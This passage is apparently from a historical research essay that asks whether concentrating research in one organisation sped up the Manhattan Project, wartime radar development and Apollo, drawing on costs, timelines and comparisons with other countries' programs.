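| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188 | 60% |
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | 512 | 26% |
| Y-12 (electromagnetic) | 478 | 24% |
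| S-50 (thermal diffusion) | 16 | 1% |
| Hanford | 390 | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |

The indented figures for Oak Ridge exclude its town, utilities and pilot reactor. Aircraft and crew training, government overhead and heavy-water plants account for the remaining 7 percent. About two-thirds of all spending went to construction and one-third to operation. The uranium route cost roughly three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

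Ord divides the work into "insight" and "grind". Insight is sudden progress by highly talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress from large amounts of money or less skilled labor. Some tasks fall between the two, but the distinction helps explain the budget. Los Alamos and other research took only 8 percent of it, while uranium enrichment, which was mostly grind, took more than half.

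The 8 percent figure understates how much the project depended on insight, because scientists were cheap to employ but hard to find. More money would have added factories much more easily than scientists like von Neumann. Ord cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, while radar and other war work also needed scientists. He doubts that any country could have gained many more elite scientists before the war ended.

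A poorer program would have had to work out in advance which enrichment process was best, which nobody could do in 1942. Groves had enough money to build two plants and find out. In October of that year, he said that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money. But a plant was useful only if somebody had found a design that worked. The project gave up on the centrifuge because it lacked such a design, though small teams made it work after the war with fairly modest changes.

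### A search or a construction job?

Lenfle describes the Manhattan Project as a search in which managers could not list the possible problems beforehand, let alone assign probabilities to them. This differs from its reputation as a planned engineering job, in which the science was known, the goal was fixed and the government supplied the money. Until mid-1944, managers pursued the alternatives in competition with each other. They then added a method they had once rejected, combined processes that had been competing, and moved staff from one bomb design to another. Lenfle argues that economists had missed these options because they treated parallel approaches as a choice among solutions known from the start. In a related paper quoted by Acquisition Talk, Lenfle and Christoph Loch report that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the project really worked.

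The older picture also has much to support it. Gosling writes that the Army's organization was in many ways like a large construction company, buying land, hiring contractors and building housing. Groves set deadlines and froze designs even when he knew that later research would require changes. He also told scientists not to pursue questions unrelated to the bomb. By Lenfle's own account, the last six months were mainly development and production.

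The better description depends on whether one looks at the spending or the decisions. Most of the money went to construction, but the decisions that rescued both bombs in 1944 were responses to problems nobody had planned for. Lenfle considers powerful management of the whole project essential to this way of working. Because the evidence comes from a single project that succeeded with almost unlimited resources, we cannot tell from it how often the same strategy fails, or how well it would work for a program that could afford only one or two of the routes.

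## How much later would the bomb have come from a smaller or divided effort?

Five major powers tried to develop an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and only the United States succeeded before it ended. The other four programs make a rough natural experiment, because they shared a goal and started from the same published physics. But all four were far smaller than the American program, so they are better evidence about the size of an effort than about its organization.

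### Four smaller programs

| Country | Start | Scale | Main obstacles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1940 | Moderate government support | Too little industry to spare in wartime | Joined the American program; tested its own bomb in 1952 |
| Germany | 1939 | Moderate government support; about 20 experimental reactors | No large-scale enrichment; impure graphite; scarce heavy water; bombing | No self-sustaining reaction |
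| Japan | 1941 | About 100 researchers | Scarce uranium | No bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1939 | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 | Invasion; scarce uranium; a mistake about reactor design | Tested a bomb in 1949 |

Most of these entries come from Ord. The number of German reactors comes from *Piles of piles* (Reed 2020), which counts about 60 American reactors up to the end of 1946. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

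Britain had strong physicists but could not spare the industrial capacity. In July 1941 its MAUD Committee, the scientists who studied the bomb for the government, estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American uranium plants eventually cost more than 40 times as much. Even with their low estimate, the British scientists thought a bomb was too hard for Britain but perhaps not very hard for the United States, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014).

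The Soviet Union gave its program a much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941. Two years later it had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, and a graphite reactor needs about 50. Soviet physicists had also concluded that any reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only uranium mixed evenly with the moderator, the material that slows the neutrons. Lumps of uranium spaced out in the moderator can sustain a reaction without enrichment, but the physicists worked this out only in 1943, after spies reported that the British and Americans were planning reactors with natural uranium.

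### Germany's rival groups

The German program was divided as well as small. In April 1939 two groups of scientists wrote to different ministries about fission, and two programs began. The physicist Abraham Esau ran one for the education ministry, and Kurt Diebner ran the other for the Army. When war broke out, the Army ordered Esau's office to stop and took its uranium. It also took over a physics institute in Berlin as a central laboratory. But Werner Heisenberg's group and Diebner's group kept building separate reactors until almost the end of the war.

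Walther Gerlach, who took charge in January 1944, had insisted on absolute authority over the funds but still let both groups continue. In early 1945 he had the materials for the largest reactor moved to Diebner's laboratory for safety. Heisenberg pressed him to move them again, and most of a month passed before rebuilding began.

Reed argues that the contrast between the German and American programs shows that complex projects need effective organization as well as capable scientists. That is plausible, but Germany decided against a large program before most of these quarrels could do much harm. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the Army told the institutes that it could justify the work only if a use was certain in the foreseeable future. It then cut its funding and gave up control. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could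 not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved little more than building work, including a bunker for a reactor.

Merging the two groups might have given Germany a working reactor sooner, since they were splitting scarce uranium and heavy water, but it would not have provided the factories that a bomb required. From 1943 onward, Allied bombing also forced the laboratories to move repeatedly, and the Allies sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied heavy water. Germany's failure is therefore mainly evidence about resources and only weak evidence that division slows research.

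### The programs after Hiroshima

The postwar programs are easier to compare because they all succeeded.

| Country | Decision to build | First test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1941 | July 1945 | 3 years 8 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months |
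| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months |

Some of the decision dates are matters of judgment. The American date is when President Roosevelt approved an expanded program, about a year before the Army began building factories. The Soviet date is when an existing program grew to full scale. France began secret preparations in 1954, but its government did not formally order a test until April 1958.

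None of the later countries built a bomb faster than the United States had, although all of them knew from the start that it was possible. That knowledge made the attempt much less risky. Ord compares a government's position before Hiroshima to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers, because a country could spend a fortune and get nothing. Later countries could also read the Smyth Report, which the United States published three days after bombing Nagasaki. It described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production.

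The Soviet Union also had help from its spies, who delivered about 10,000 typewritten pages, including a very detailed account of the implosion bomb in October 1945. Ord reports that historians often estimate that this saved one to two years. The two-year figure is based mainly on the Soviets having learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Igor Kurchatov, who headed the Soviet program, thought that captured German uranium brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that the Soviets also seized whole laboratories and took German scientists to work in the Soviet Union. These gains overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the effect.

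The Soviet test came four years after the American one. Without espionage it might have come in 1950 or 1951, five or six years behind. Without Hiroshima's proof that a bomb could work, the gap would probably have been longer. But Britain might have built a bomb sooner if its scientists had not spent the later war years helping the Americans. A reasonable guess is that the crash program put the United States five years ahead of other countries. That lead mostly reflects money, priority and scientific strength. Differences in pooling cannot explain much of it, because all the postwar programs were also single national efforts.

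### Estimates of the delay

The available estimates of how long a slower American program would have taken are vague. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, starts from early 1941, when the American Uranium Committee thought that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely soon. Wellerstein considers it unlikely that the United States would have had a usable bomb by July or August 1945 if that view had not changed. Wellerstein bases this judgment on the view that the turning point was the British report, not Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt. The paper gives no alternative date and warns that nobody can know what would have followed from changing one fact about the past.

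Forecasts from the time are more precise, but they cover only the full effort. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years if the country made every possible effort. The attack on Hiroshima came about three years and nine months later. In late 1942 Bush expected production to begin around the end of 1944 or the start of 1945. This was also close, though Wellerstein calls it partly a coincidence because the project did not follow the path Bush expected. The forecasts were much more accurate about dates than about cost. They imply that anything less than a full effort would have produced a bomb too late for the war, but they don't give an estimate of the delay.

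The project may also have been lucky to finish when it did. A HistoryNet article argues that it was "far from inevitable" that the project's scientists would solve their bomb-design problems by 1945. If so, using July 1945 as the baseline overstates how quickly a similar program would usually finish.

In hindsight, a program that skipped uranium enrichment might have had a bomb at about the same time for much less money, because the plutonium route was much cheaper than the uranium route and produced a bomb just as soon. But nobody knew this in 1942, and when the plutonium gun failed in the summer of 1944, the uranium bomb was the only design the laboratory could count on. The extra factories were mostly insurance against the failure of implosion, the remaining plutonium design. How much time they saved on average depends on how likely that failure was, which nobody can now measure.

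### Would an earlier start have saved more?

Ord points out that a badly run committee with few resources held up the American program for three years, half the length of the war. The first government contribution, in March 1939, was $1,500 for Enrico Fermi's experiments at Columbia. As late as June 1941, Lyman Briggs, who chaired the Uranium Committee, asked for $583,000 for a six-month program and got $241,000.

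The supply of graphite illustrates the effect of the delay. A graphite reactor needs graphite almost free of boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. In early 1941 Leo Szilard pressed National Carbon, the largest American manufacturer, to find a way to remove the boron. The company replied that this would take more research than it considered desirable. In 1942, according to *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024), a physicist on the project offered the company the highest wartime priority. Within a week the government took over its production capacity, and by November the company was making graphite pure enough for the first self-sustaining reactor.

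Higher priority a year earlier might have brought that step forward by many months. The physicists would still have needed a suitable raw material, which they found only after visiting a smaller company in the winter of 1941–42. With more support, they could have started looking for it sooner.

Two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in February 1940 that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235. Roosevelt approved the expanded American program in November 1941. If the United States had acted on the British calculation at once, it might have had the bomb up to about 21 months sooner. The gain would probably have been smaller, because chemists did not isolate plutonium until early 1941 and factory designers had to wait for other results.

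There is a good argument for an earlier start, because another few hundred thousand dollars in 1940 could have brought the bomb months sooner, while extra money in 1944 could not supply more first-rate scientists. But the project would still have needed the later spending to build the factories. The slow start also doesn't support pooling as such, since the Uranium Committee was already the central body, and its chairman filed away the British report that contradicted the committee's pessimism. According to Wellerstein, Bush took control of fission research after a visitor from the separate British program convinced him and several colleagues that a bomb was practical.

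### Mistakes that other programs corrected

The British report also corrected a mistake in the physics. A bomb needs a chain reaction carried by fast neutrons. With slow neutrons, which uranium-235 absorbs more readily, the material heats up and flies apart before much of it has reacted. Ord says that the American program did not consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British explained the problem and its solution. The Americans knew about fast neutrons, since Reed mentions research on them in the winter of 1939–40, but had not connected them to a practical bomb. The Soviet program worked out the need for fast neutrons, but the German program apparently did not.

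Information also went from the United States to Britain. British scientists had rejected graphite for reactors because they measured it wrongly, and the Americans later told them of the error. A French group had reached a similar conclusion about graphite after building a test pile with it in Grenoble in late 1939.

Germany is the most famous case, but the usual account of it is probably wrong. Ord and Reed both write that Germany gave up graphite because Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement in January 1941, and Ord adds that the Germans never discovered the mistake. Park and colleagues came to a different conclusion after studying the original reports. Bothe burned a sample of graphite, measured how many neutrons the ash absorbed, and attributed the rest of the graphite's absorption to carbon. Much of the boron had escaped during the burning, so boron had caused some of the absorption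 he attributed to carbon. Fermi found the same puzzling shortfall in American ash within two weeks of Bothe.

Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported the boron that April. The Army acknowledged it in its February 1942 review but judged that German industry could not make purer graphite. Park and colleagues think the Army was right. They recalculated the neutron absorption of the German graphite as 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the final American product and 3.2 for pure carbon. The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for making steel.

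The recalculation is persuasive because the measured absorption agrees closely with the amount of boron Hanle found. If it is correct, better communication would not have given Germany a practical graphite reactor, and the graphite story is weaker evidence for sharing results than it first appears. Communication still failed, however. The Army sent reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's finding, although both worked for the same program.

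Separate groups can also make the same mistake. Fermi, Heisenberg and Bothe all relied on an inaccurate figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, taken from a 1935 experiment at Columbia, and the error threw off their absorption results by about 20 percent. Having several groups helped when they reached different answers and could compare them. The British and Americans did this by exchanging reports and visitors, and the Soviets used spies to learn what other groups had found.

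### The abandoned centrifuge

The centrifuge is the best-known opportunity the Manhattan Project missed. Scherer notes that in December 1941 it was one of the two most promising ways to enrich uranium. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that it received nearly four times as much money that year as gaseous diffusion. The project cancelled the planned centrifuge plant in November 1942 but continued some research. Two models ran at a pilot plant before Groves ended the work in January 1944, according to the Department of Energy.

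Reed found in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that by then engineers had tested a full-size prototype centrifuge at nearly production speed, and that pilot units were enriching uranium almost as well as theory predicted. But they still lacked a machine that ran reliably for long periods.

After the war, two prisoners of the Soviets, the German physicist Max Steenbeck and the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, solved most of the gas centrifuge's mechanical problems. They balanced the rotor on the tip of a needle, used loose bearings so that it could spin around its own center of mass, and drove it with electromagnetic fields. Wellerstein quotes the nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp, who found that engineers had known the underlying techniques since before the Manhattan Project. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) describes the United States as the early leader in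 a technology it dropped while still immature.

Ord puts the centrifuge at about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today, 2008) say a typical centrifuge plant uses 160 watts per square meter, compared with 10,000 for gaseous diffusion.

The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. These figures come from Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), as quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programs and found that 14 countries had succeeded with very few people and resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech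 Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). Many of those programs came after Zippe had demonstrated a working design, so they don't show that a small team could have invented one during the war.

Wellerstein points out that the Manhattan Project paid for many enrichment methods but usually gave each one to a single laboratory under one leading scientist. The centrifuge went to Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia, and nobody else was assigned to try a different design when his ran into trouble, though a second team would have cost very little compared with a factory.

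It is less clear that a second team would have succeeded in time. Britain and the Soviet Union also worked on centrifuges during the war and ran into practical trouble. According to Ord, the American and Soviet teams struggled because they both settled too quickly on a basic design and then made only small changes to it. Two separate efforts therefore made the same mistake, and the successful design came only in the 1950s.

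The most specific claim about lost time comes from Edward Teller, a physicist on the project. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford recalls Teller saying that choosing gaseous diffusion over the centrifuge delayed the end of the war by about a year. Benford adds that another six months' work would have solved the centrifuge's problems "without question", giving the United States a bomb by the spring of 1944.

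That claim is too confident. Benford was promoting a novel whose hero is his father-in-law, who had worked on the centrifuge, and the account of Teller's view comes from memory of a lunch conversation decades earlier. Centrifuge research also continued for more than a year after the plant was cancelled without producing a machine the project was willing to rely on. Even with a reliable machine, the project would have had to build thousands of them and finish a bomb design at Los Alamos, which opened only in the spring of 1943. A better centrifuge might have saved up to a year, but only if someone had found Zippe's solutions about ten years early.

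## Did concentrating radar research in one laboratory speed it up?

Radar allows a closer comparison of dispersed and pooled research than the atomic bomb does, because both approaches produced working equipment. In the 1930s, small groups in several countries built radar sets in secret from one another. From late 1940, one laboratory at MIT led American work on a new and much more precise kind of radar. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory had wartime money and started with a British invention that the earlier groups lacked.

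A radar set sends out a short pulse of radio waves and measures how long the echo takes to return. The echo from an object 1,000 yards away returns after about six millionths of a second. The antenna concentrates the pulses into a beam. The echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the object, which shows the object's direction.

For an antenna of a given size, the beam's width is proportional to the wavelength. Many radar sets at the start of the war used waves about 1.5 meters long. Cutting the wavelength to 10 centimeters makes the beam 15 times narrower, or allows an antenna one-fifteenth as wide to produce the same beam. This mattered most for aircraft, which could not carry large antennas. Engineers in several countries understood the advantages of these short waves, called microwaves, but could not generate them with enough power.

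### Separate inventions in the 1930s

Scientists in the United States, Britain, France and Germany developed radar independently. *Radar*, a 1945 official American account by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, calls the similarity of their results remarkable. When British and American officials compared equipment in September 1940, they found that a British set for detecting low-flying aircraft and a US Navy set used the same frequency. Some of this work was duplicated effort, but it also meant that no country's radar depended on a single group having the idea.

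The United States had useful radar before the MIT laboratory had delivered anything for combat. The US Navy's own laboratory detected an aircraft with pulsed radar in late 1934. Four years later, the Navy secretly hired the electronics company RCA to build a competing set. In trials in January 1939, the Navy laboratory's set detected aircraft up to 48 miles away, while RCA's worked poorly beyond 5 miles, according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), an Office of the Secretary of Defense study of wartime research in four countries. By December 1941, every American aircraft carrier had air-warning radar, and the Army had more than 350 sets for directing searchlights and anti-aircraft guns.

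Britain first tested radar in February 1935 and had a chain of 18 warning stations by September 1939. Its sets were less advanced than Germany's, but it had the advantage of a central system that compared the stations' reports and could pass them to fighter controllers in as little as four minutes.

The microwave problem delayed everyone working on radar. The US Army's laboratory tried very short waves in the early 1930s, but its equipment could detect a vehicle no more than 250 feet away, and by 1936 the laboratory had switched to the Navy's methods.

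In February 1940, John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham whose group worked for the British Admiralty, built a cavity magnetron. In this vacuum tube, electrons sweep past hollows cut into a copper block and make them resonate at microwave frequencies. It produced kilowatts at a wavelength of about 10 centimeters, roughly a thousand times as much power as the best alternatives. Others had worked along similar lines. *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar* (Grant, 2024) covers cavity magnetrons from before 1939 and from other countries, as well as the British company GEC's engineering improvements to the Birmingham design.

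### The magnetron reaches America

In September 1940 the chemist Henry Tizard led a British mission to Washington to exchange military secrets. According to MIT News, the mission originally aimed to get the magnetron mass-produced in America. OSRD's predecessor, the National Defense Research Committee, had already set up a Microwave Committee that July, although it knew of no adequate source of microwave power.

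According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the committee and the British visitors planned the basic structure of an American program over three weeks. The visitors provided the key device and also recommended a large central laboratory staffed by civilian scientists, on the British model.

The Radiation Laboratory began research that November, months before its contract was final. It grew from about 20 scientists at the start to more than 1,000 people by the end of 1942. Its staff peaked at nearly 4,000 in August 1945, including 1,189 scientists and engineers.

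| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1940 | The cavity magnetron works at Birmingham |
| September 1940 | The Tizard mission shows it to the Americans |
| November 1940 | The Radiation Laboratory opens |
| January 1941 | Its first microwave set picks up echoes |
| March 1941 | A microwave set flies in a bomber |
| May 1941 | An experimental sea-search set operates on a destroyer |
| June 1941 | The Navy orders a production version |
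| End of 1941 | No microwave set has yet reached operational use |
| November 1942 | Microwave ground sets see combat in North Africa |

The laboratory got its first echoes after about two months, but its ground equipment was not used in combat until two years after the laboratory opened. Much of that time went into turning prototypes into reliable products. The scientists had expected to hand their models to manufacturers, but copies often performed worse than the originals. Companies began sending engineers to MIT to learn about a device before producing it, and the laboratory's researchers followed projects into the factory. Gross and Sampat report that manufacturers also had to train staff, obtain test equipment and coordinate hundreds of subcontractors.

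### Why the laboratory stayed together

The laboratory started with three projects: a radar for night fighters, a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system. Gross and Sampat count more than 100 systems that it had worked on by the end of the war, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense counts 150. These included radars for finding submarines, detecting distant aircraft and guiding pilots to land in bad weather.

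Many of these systems used similar parts, so the laboratory initially formed groups around components such as antennas, receivers and transmitter tubes. One group's improvement could then be used in several radars. Ideas also spread between projects. During the March 1941 flights, researchers testing a night-fighter radar discovered that it was very good at finding ships. That August the physicist Luis Alvarez watched a demonstration of the gun-aiming radar and realized that a set accurate enough to aim at an aircraft could also guide one to a runway. His first trials with the gun-aiming set failed because it sometimes tracked the aircraft's reflection in the ground. He solved this by using separate radars with a shorter wavelength.

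As the laboratory grew, someone proposed dividing its microwave work among several universities because the laboratory was becoming too large to run efficiently. The National Defense Research Committee refused because it thought a division "would impair its efficiency" and make security and coordination harder. Guerlac gives this account in *Radar in World War II* and adds that some fundamental research could have been spread out more easily. He was the laboratory's own historian, which is a reason for caution. The committee's reasons are plausible for equipment with so many shared parts, but it never tried dividing the work.

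A similar argument took place inside the laboratory after Pearl Harbor. Edward Bowen, a British radar scientist who had come with the Tizard mission, proposed three independent units for ground, ship and airborne radar. Researchers in the component groups objected because they wanted to stay in contact with people working on different systems. The director, Lee DuBridge, compromised in March 1942 by creating divisions for particular uses while keeping the component groups.

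The researchers improved the radar mainly step by step. The first set, in January 1941, had separate antennas for sending and receiving, which was impractical in an aircraft. Six days later they had a switch that protected the receiver during each outgoing pulse, so one antenna could do both jobs. Flight tests in March revealed more problems. In Scherer's model, working in sequence is better when each trial guides the next, as it did here.

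Gross and Sampat add that the science of radar was already advanced in 1940, especially once Britain had supplied the magnetron, so there was less need to fund several rival solutions, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium enrichment. The laboratory ran many projects at once, but most were for different uses. By the autumn of 1941, for example, it had at least five projects for detecting ships from the air, each designed for a different type of aircraft.

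Countermeasures, or ways to jam or confuse enemy radar, were an exception to the policy of keeping radar research together. This work began in a division of the Radiation Laboratory but moved in 1942 to a new laboratory at Harvard, which grew to about 800 people. Gross and Sampat attribute the move to differences in objectives, staff, culture and security requirements. Secrecy was especially important because either side could use a jamming method once it learned of it. By late 1941 Britain had foil strips that confused radar, but it did not use them over Germany until July 1943, partly for fear that the Germans would copy them. German researchers had developed similar strips, and their superiors forbade further study for the same reason.

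American radar research was never fully concentrated in one laboratory. The Radiation Laboratory received about two-thirds of OSRD's spending on radar, and companies and other universities received the rest. The armed services also expanded their own laboratories: one Army radar laboratory in New Jersey grew to more than 3,000 people, and the Navy's radar section grew to 600. The success of American radar is therefore evidence for a large central laboratory working alongside others, which is a weaker form of pooling than a single national laboratory.

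### Germany and Japan

Germany entered the war with the widest range of radar sets and the best technology, and its researchers had been the first to explore microwaves systematically. But its military services and companies cooperated badly. In 1934 the Navy scientist Rudolf Kühnhold proposed joint work to Telefunken, a major electronics company. Telefunken refused, so he went to a new firm, which produced an excellent aircraft-warning radar. The Navy hid this radar from the air force until July 1938, and when Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, complained, it told him to invent his own.

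The most damaging choice was an official decision in January 1939 to concentrate on longer wavelengths. Germany was short of technical staff and had no sufficiently powerful microwave source. All German sets until the middle of the war used wavelengths of 53 centimeters or more. When a Telefunken engineer proposed a 20-centimeter radar for night fighters in 1941, he was told there was no time to experiment and that the company should use its experience with 50-centimeter sets. The air force centralized responsibility for radar development in May 1942, but this did not close the gap.

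In February 1943 a British bomber carrying H2S, a microwave radar that showed the ground below, crashed near Rotterdam. Within three weeks the Germans had formed a committee of scientists and manufacturers to copy it. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows the committee's minutes. By May, Telefunken had delivered four copies of the British magnetron, and by late June the Germans had a rebuilt set running on top of a Berlin bunker.

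Producing more magnetrons was harder. In June, two factories together were making about five a week. Around September, the plant that had become the main supplier was destroyed, and the committee planned on no more than five a month from Telefunken. The first rebuilt set had a range of 6 kilometers in flight, though the engineers thought at least 20 should have been possible. Bauer blames these problems on bombing, a shortage of engineers and overstretched factories, and rejects the idea that the Germans did not understand the technology. A recollection on Web of Stories gives weak support to his view. In it, a former Telefunken employee tells a British radar scientist over dinner after the war that the Germans already knew about the magnetron.

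Japan also had technical talent. In 1926 Hidetsugu Yagi invented an antenna that Britain and the United States later used in airborne radar. Japanese engineers had magnetrons of their own, and in 1939 the Navy used a 10-centimeter set to detect ships up to 5 kilometers away. But neither the Army nor the Navy made a serious commitment to radar before the war in Europe began. Naval officers worried that radar signals would reveal a ship's position. They changed their minds after British ships surprised an Italian squadron at night in March 1941, and the Navy ordered a crash program that August. Its first production sets for detecting aircraft were ready in November and had a range of about 35 miles. The US Navy's set had reached 48 miles almost three years earlier.

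The Office of the Secretary of Defense concludes from these cases that large research efforts benefit from central direction. Japan partly supports that conclusion, because its Army and Navy ran separate programs and built sets that were sometimes incompatible. But separate programs cannot be the whole explanation, because the Royal Navy insisted on its own radar laboratory in 1935, the British Army had a separate group, and the US Army and Navy each developed their own sets. The American services did exchange information, so the German Navy's secrecy may have done more harm than the existence of several programs.

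Priorities explain more of the German delay before 1943. The decision to drop microwaves applied across the program, so in this case central direction slowed research. After the crash near Rotterdam, German engineers copied the essential parts within months, which suggests they could have made progress earlier with the staff and permission to continue, though they would still have needed to invent a magnetron as good as the British one. After 1943 the main obstacles were shortages and bombing. By late 1944 Germany had largely caught up in radar technology, but it lacked the aircraft to use its advanced sets.

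Division did more obvious harm to Germany's use of radar. Each air district defended its own area without a central room for comparing reports, and controllers sometimes sent fighters after the sounds of other German fighters. Germany did not put its air defenses under one command until February 1944. Britain had opened its central room in October 1938 and fought effectively with inferior radar sets.

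### How much time did the laboratory save?

The clearest measurable gain came from a long-range warning radar called Microwave Early Warning. The laboratory developed it, and General Electric received an order for 100 sets in the summer of 1943, with delivery expected no earlier than 1945. The laboratory agreed to build five by hand in the meantime. The first reached southern England in January 1944, about a year before a factory-made set could have arrived, and helped direct aircraft during the Normandy landings that June. But a company with the right engineers and priority for materials might have done the same without a central laboratory.

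No one has estimated how long a dispersed American microwave program with the same budget would have taken. It would probably have made substantial progress, since Bell Laboratories quickly began producing magnetrons after the British visit and some companies developed radar sets from the first idea to the finished product. Britain does not provide a dispersed program for comparison, because it also concentrated much of its microwave work in a central laboratory. The Radiation Laboratory's rapid start owed a good deal to earlier British work. British researchers had used the magnetron to track an aircraft in flight by August 1940, before the Americans had seen one.

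The laboratory probably shortened the development of many related radars and got them into use sooner by letting researchers share parts, test results and practical experience. It more plausibly saved months on each system than several years. Information sharing between allies had a larger effect on when the work could begin. In the summer of 1940 the United States already had a committee to study microwaves and companies able to build electronics, but without the British magnetron, the physicists who gathered at MIT that autumn would first have had to find a source of microwave power.

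## Did central direction get Apollo to the Moon sooner?

Apollo was more centralized than American radar research. One civilian agency, NASA, ran the whole program toward a single goal, which President Kennedy set on May 25, 1961. He wanted to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before the end of the decade. The first landing came on July 20, 1969, eight years and two months later. The Soviet Union pursued the same goal with rival design teams and failed. This contrast favors central direction, but the Soviet program also started later and had much less money, which could also explain its failure.

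### What existed in May 1961

The physics of spaceflight was decades old when Apollo began. According to *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014), the Russian theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed mathematically in 1903 that rockets could reach space, and named liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen as the most energetic propellants. The upper stages of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, burned these propellants.

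Some of the hardware existed too. NASA had taken over the F-1, a very large engine that the Air Force began developing in the 1950s, and the Saturn series of rockets, which the Army had started. A prototype of the F-1's combustion chamber had already produced more than 1.5 million pounds of thrust when Kennedy spoke, and the first Saturn I flew that October. NASA had also studied a lunar landing in 1959 and 1960. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* credits those studies for NASA's quick answer when Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States could beat the Soviets to the Moon.

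By then, Americans had spent a total of 15 minutes in space, nobody had joined two spacecraft in orbit, and some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into the lunar surface. But engineers could list most of these problems in advance and work on many of them at once. NASA's leaders thought the task was enormous but within their technical and financial reach, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

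Part of this head start came from dispersed research. In the 1950s the Army, Navy and Air Force ran separate rocket programs. The Navy's Vanguard rocket collapsed on its launch pad in December 1957, and the Army's team launched the first American satellite eight weeks later.

### The money

The space policy analyst Casey Dreier rebuilt Apollo's yearly spending from NASA's old budget submissions. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, explains that the commonly quoted total of $19.4 billion leaves out ground facilities, government salaries and some direct costs. The full figure is $25.8 billion, or $28 billion with the robotic Moon probes and Gemini, the program in which astronauts practiced joining spacecraft in orbit. Apollo11Space's *How Much Did The Apollo Program Cost?* reproduces the yearly figures:

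| Fiscal year (ending June 30) | Apollo spending ($ million) | Part spent on building facilities ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 57 | 0 |
| 1961 | 299 | 53 |
| 1962 | 881 | 252 |
| 1963 | 2,001 | 561 |
| 1964 | 3,173 | 638 |
| 1965 | 3,197 | 215 |
| 1966 | 3,334 | 29 |
| 1967 | 3,375 | 45 |
| 1968 | 3,005 | 21 |
| 1969 | 2,454 | 0 |
| 1970–73 | 4,001 | 0 |
| Total | 25,779 | 1,815 |

Spending on Apollo rose more than tenfold in three years, and NASA spent $21.8 billion before the first landing. It spent over 90 percent of the construction money between 1962 and 1965, before the Saturn V had flown. NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. Including contractors, about 400,000 people worked on Apollo at its peak.

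NASA's current Moon program, Artemis, shows roughly what the same agency does with less money. Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026) puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. Artemis is on course to spend about $105 billion between 2017 and a landing planned for 2028. That would take eleven years, even with sixty years of later technology. Dreier emphasizes timing, because Apollo's funding surged early, when the hardest design problems arose, while Artemis received about the same amount each year for most of its existence. The programs differ in other ways, such as Artemis's greater use of commercial companies. But NASA directs both, so central direction alone does not produce Apollo's speed.

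### Two decisions that saved time

NASA considered three ways of reaching the Moon. A giant new rocket could have carried a spacecraft that landed whole and flew straight home. Two Saturn V rockets could have launched separate parts for astronauts to join in Earth orbit. NASA chose the third, lunar-orbit rendezvous, in July 1962. A single Saturn V would send two craft to the Moon, where the main ship would stay in orbit while a small lander went down and came back to it. The lander did not have to carry the heat shield or the fuel for the trip home, so the mission was light enough for one rocket.

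NASA's planners expected lunar-orbit rendezvous to bring the landing forward by several months and to cost less than the alternatives. The choice of this method shows that central direction can both slow a program and speed it up. John Houbolt, an engineer at a NASA research center, argued for the method for more than a year while senior colleagues dismissed it, and he eventually bypassed his superiors. But once the agency had decided, all its centers and contractors worked to the same plan. Soviet planners adopted the method about two years later, in the plan that Siddiqi (2004) describes.

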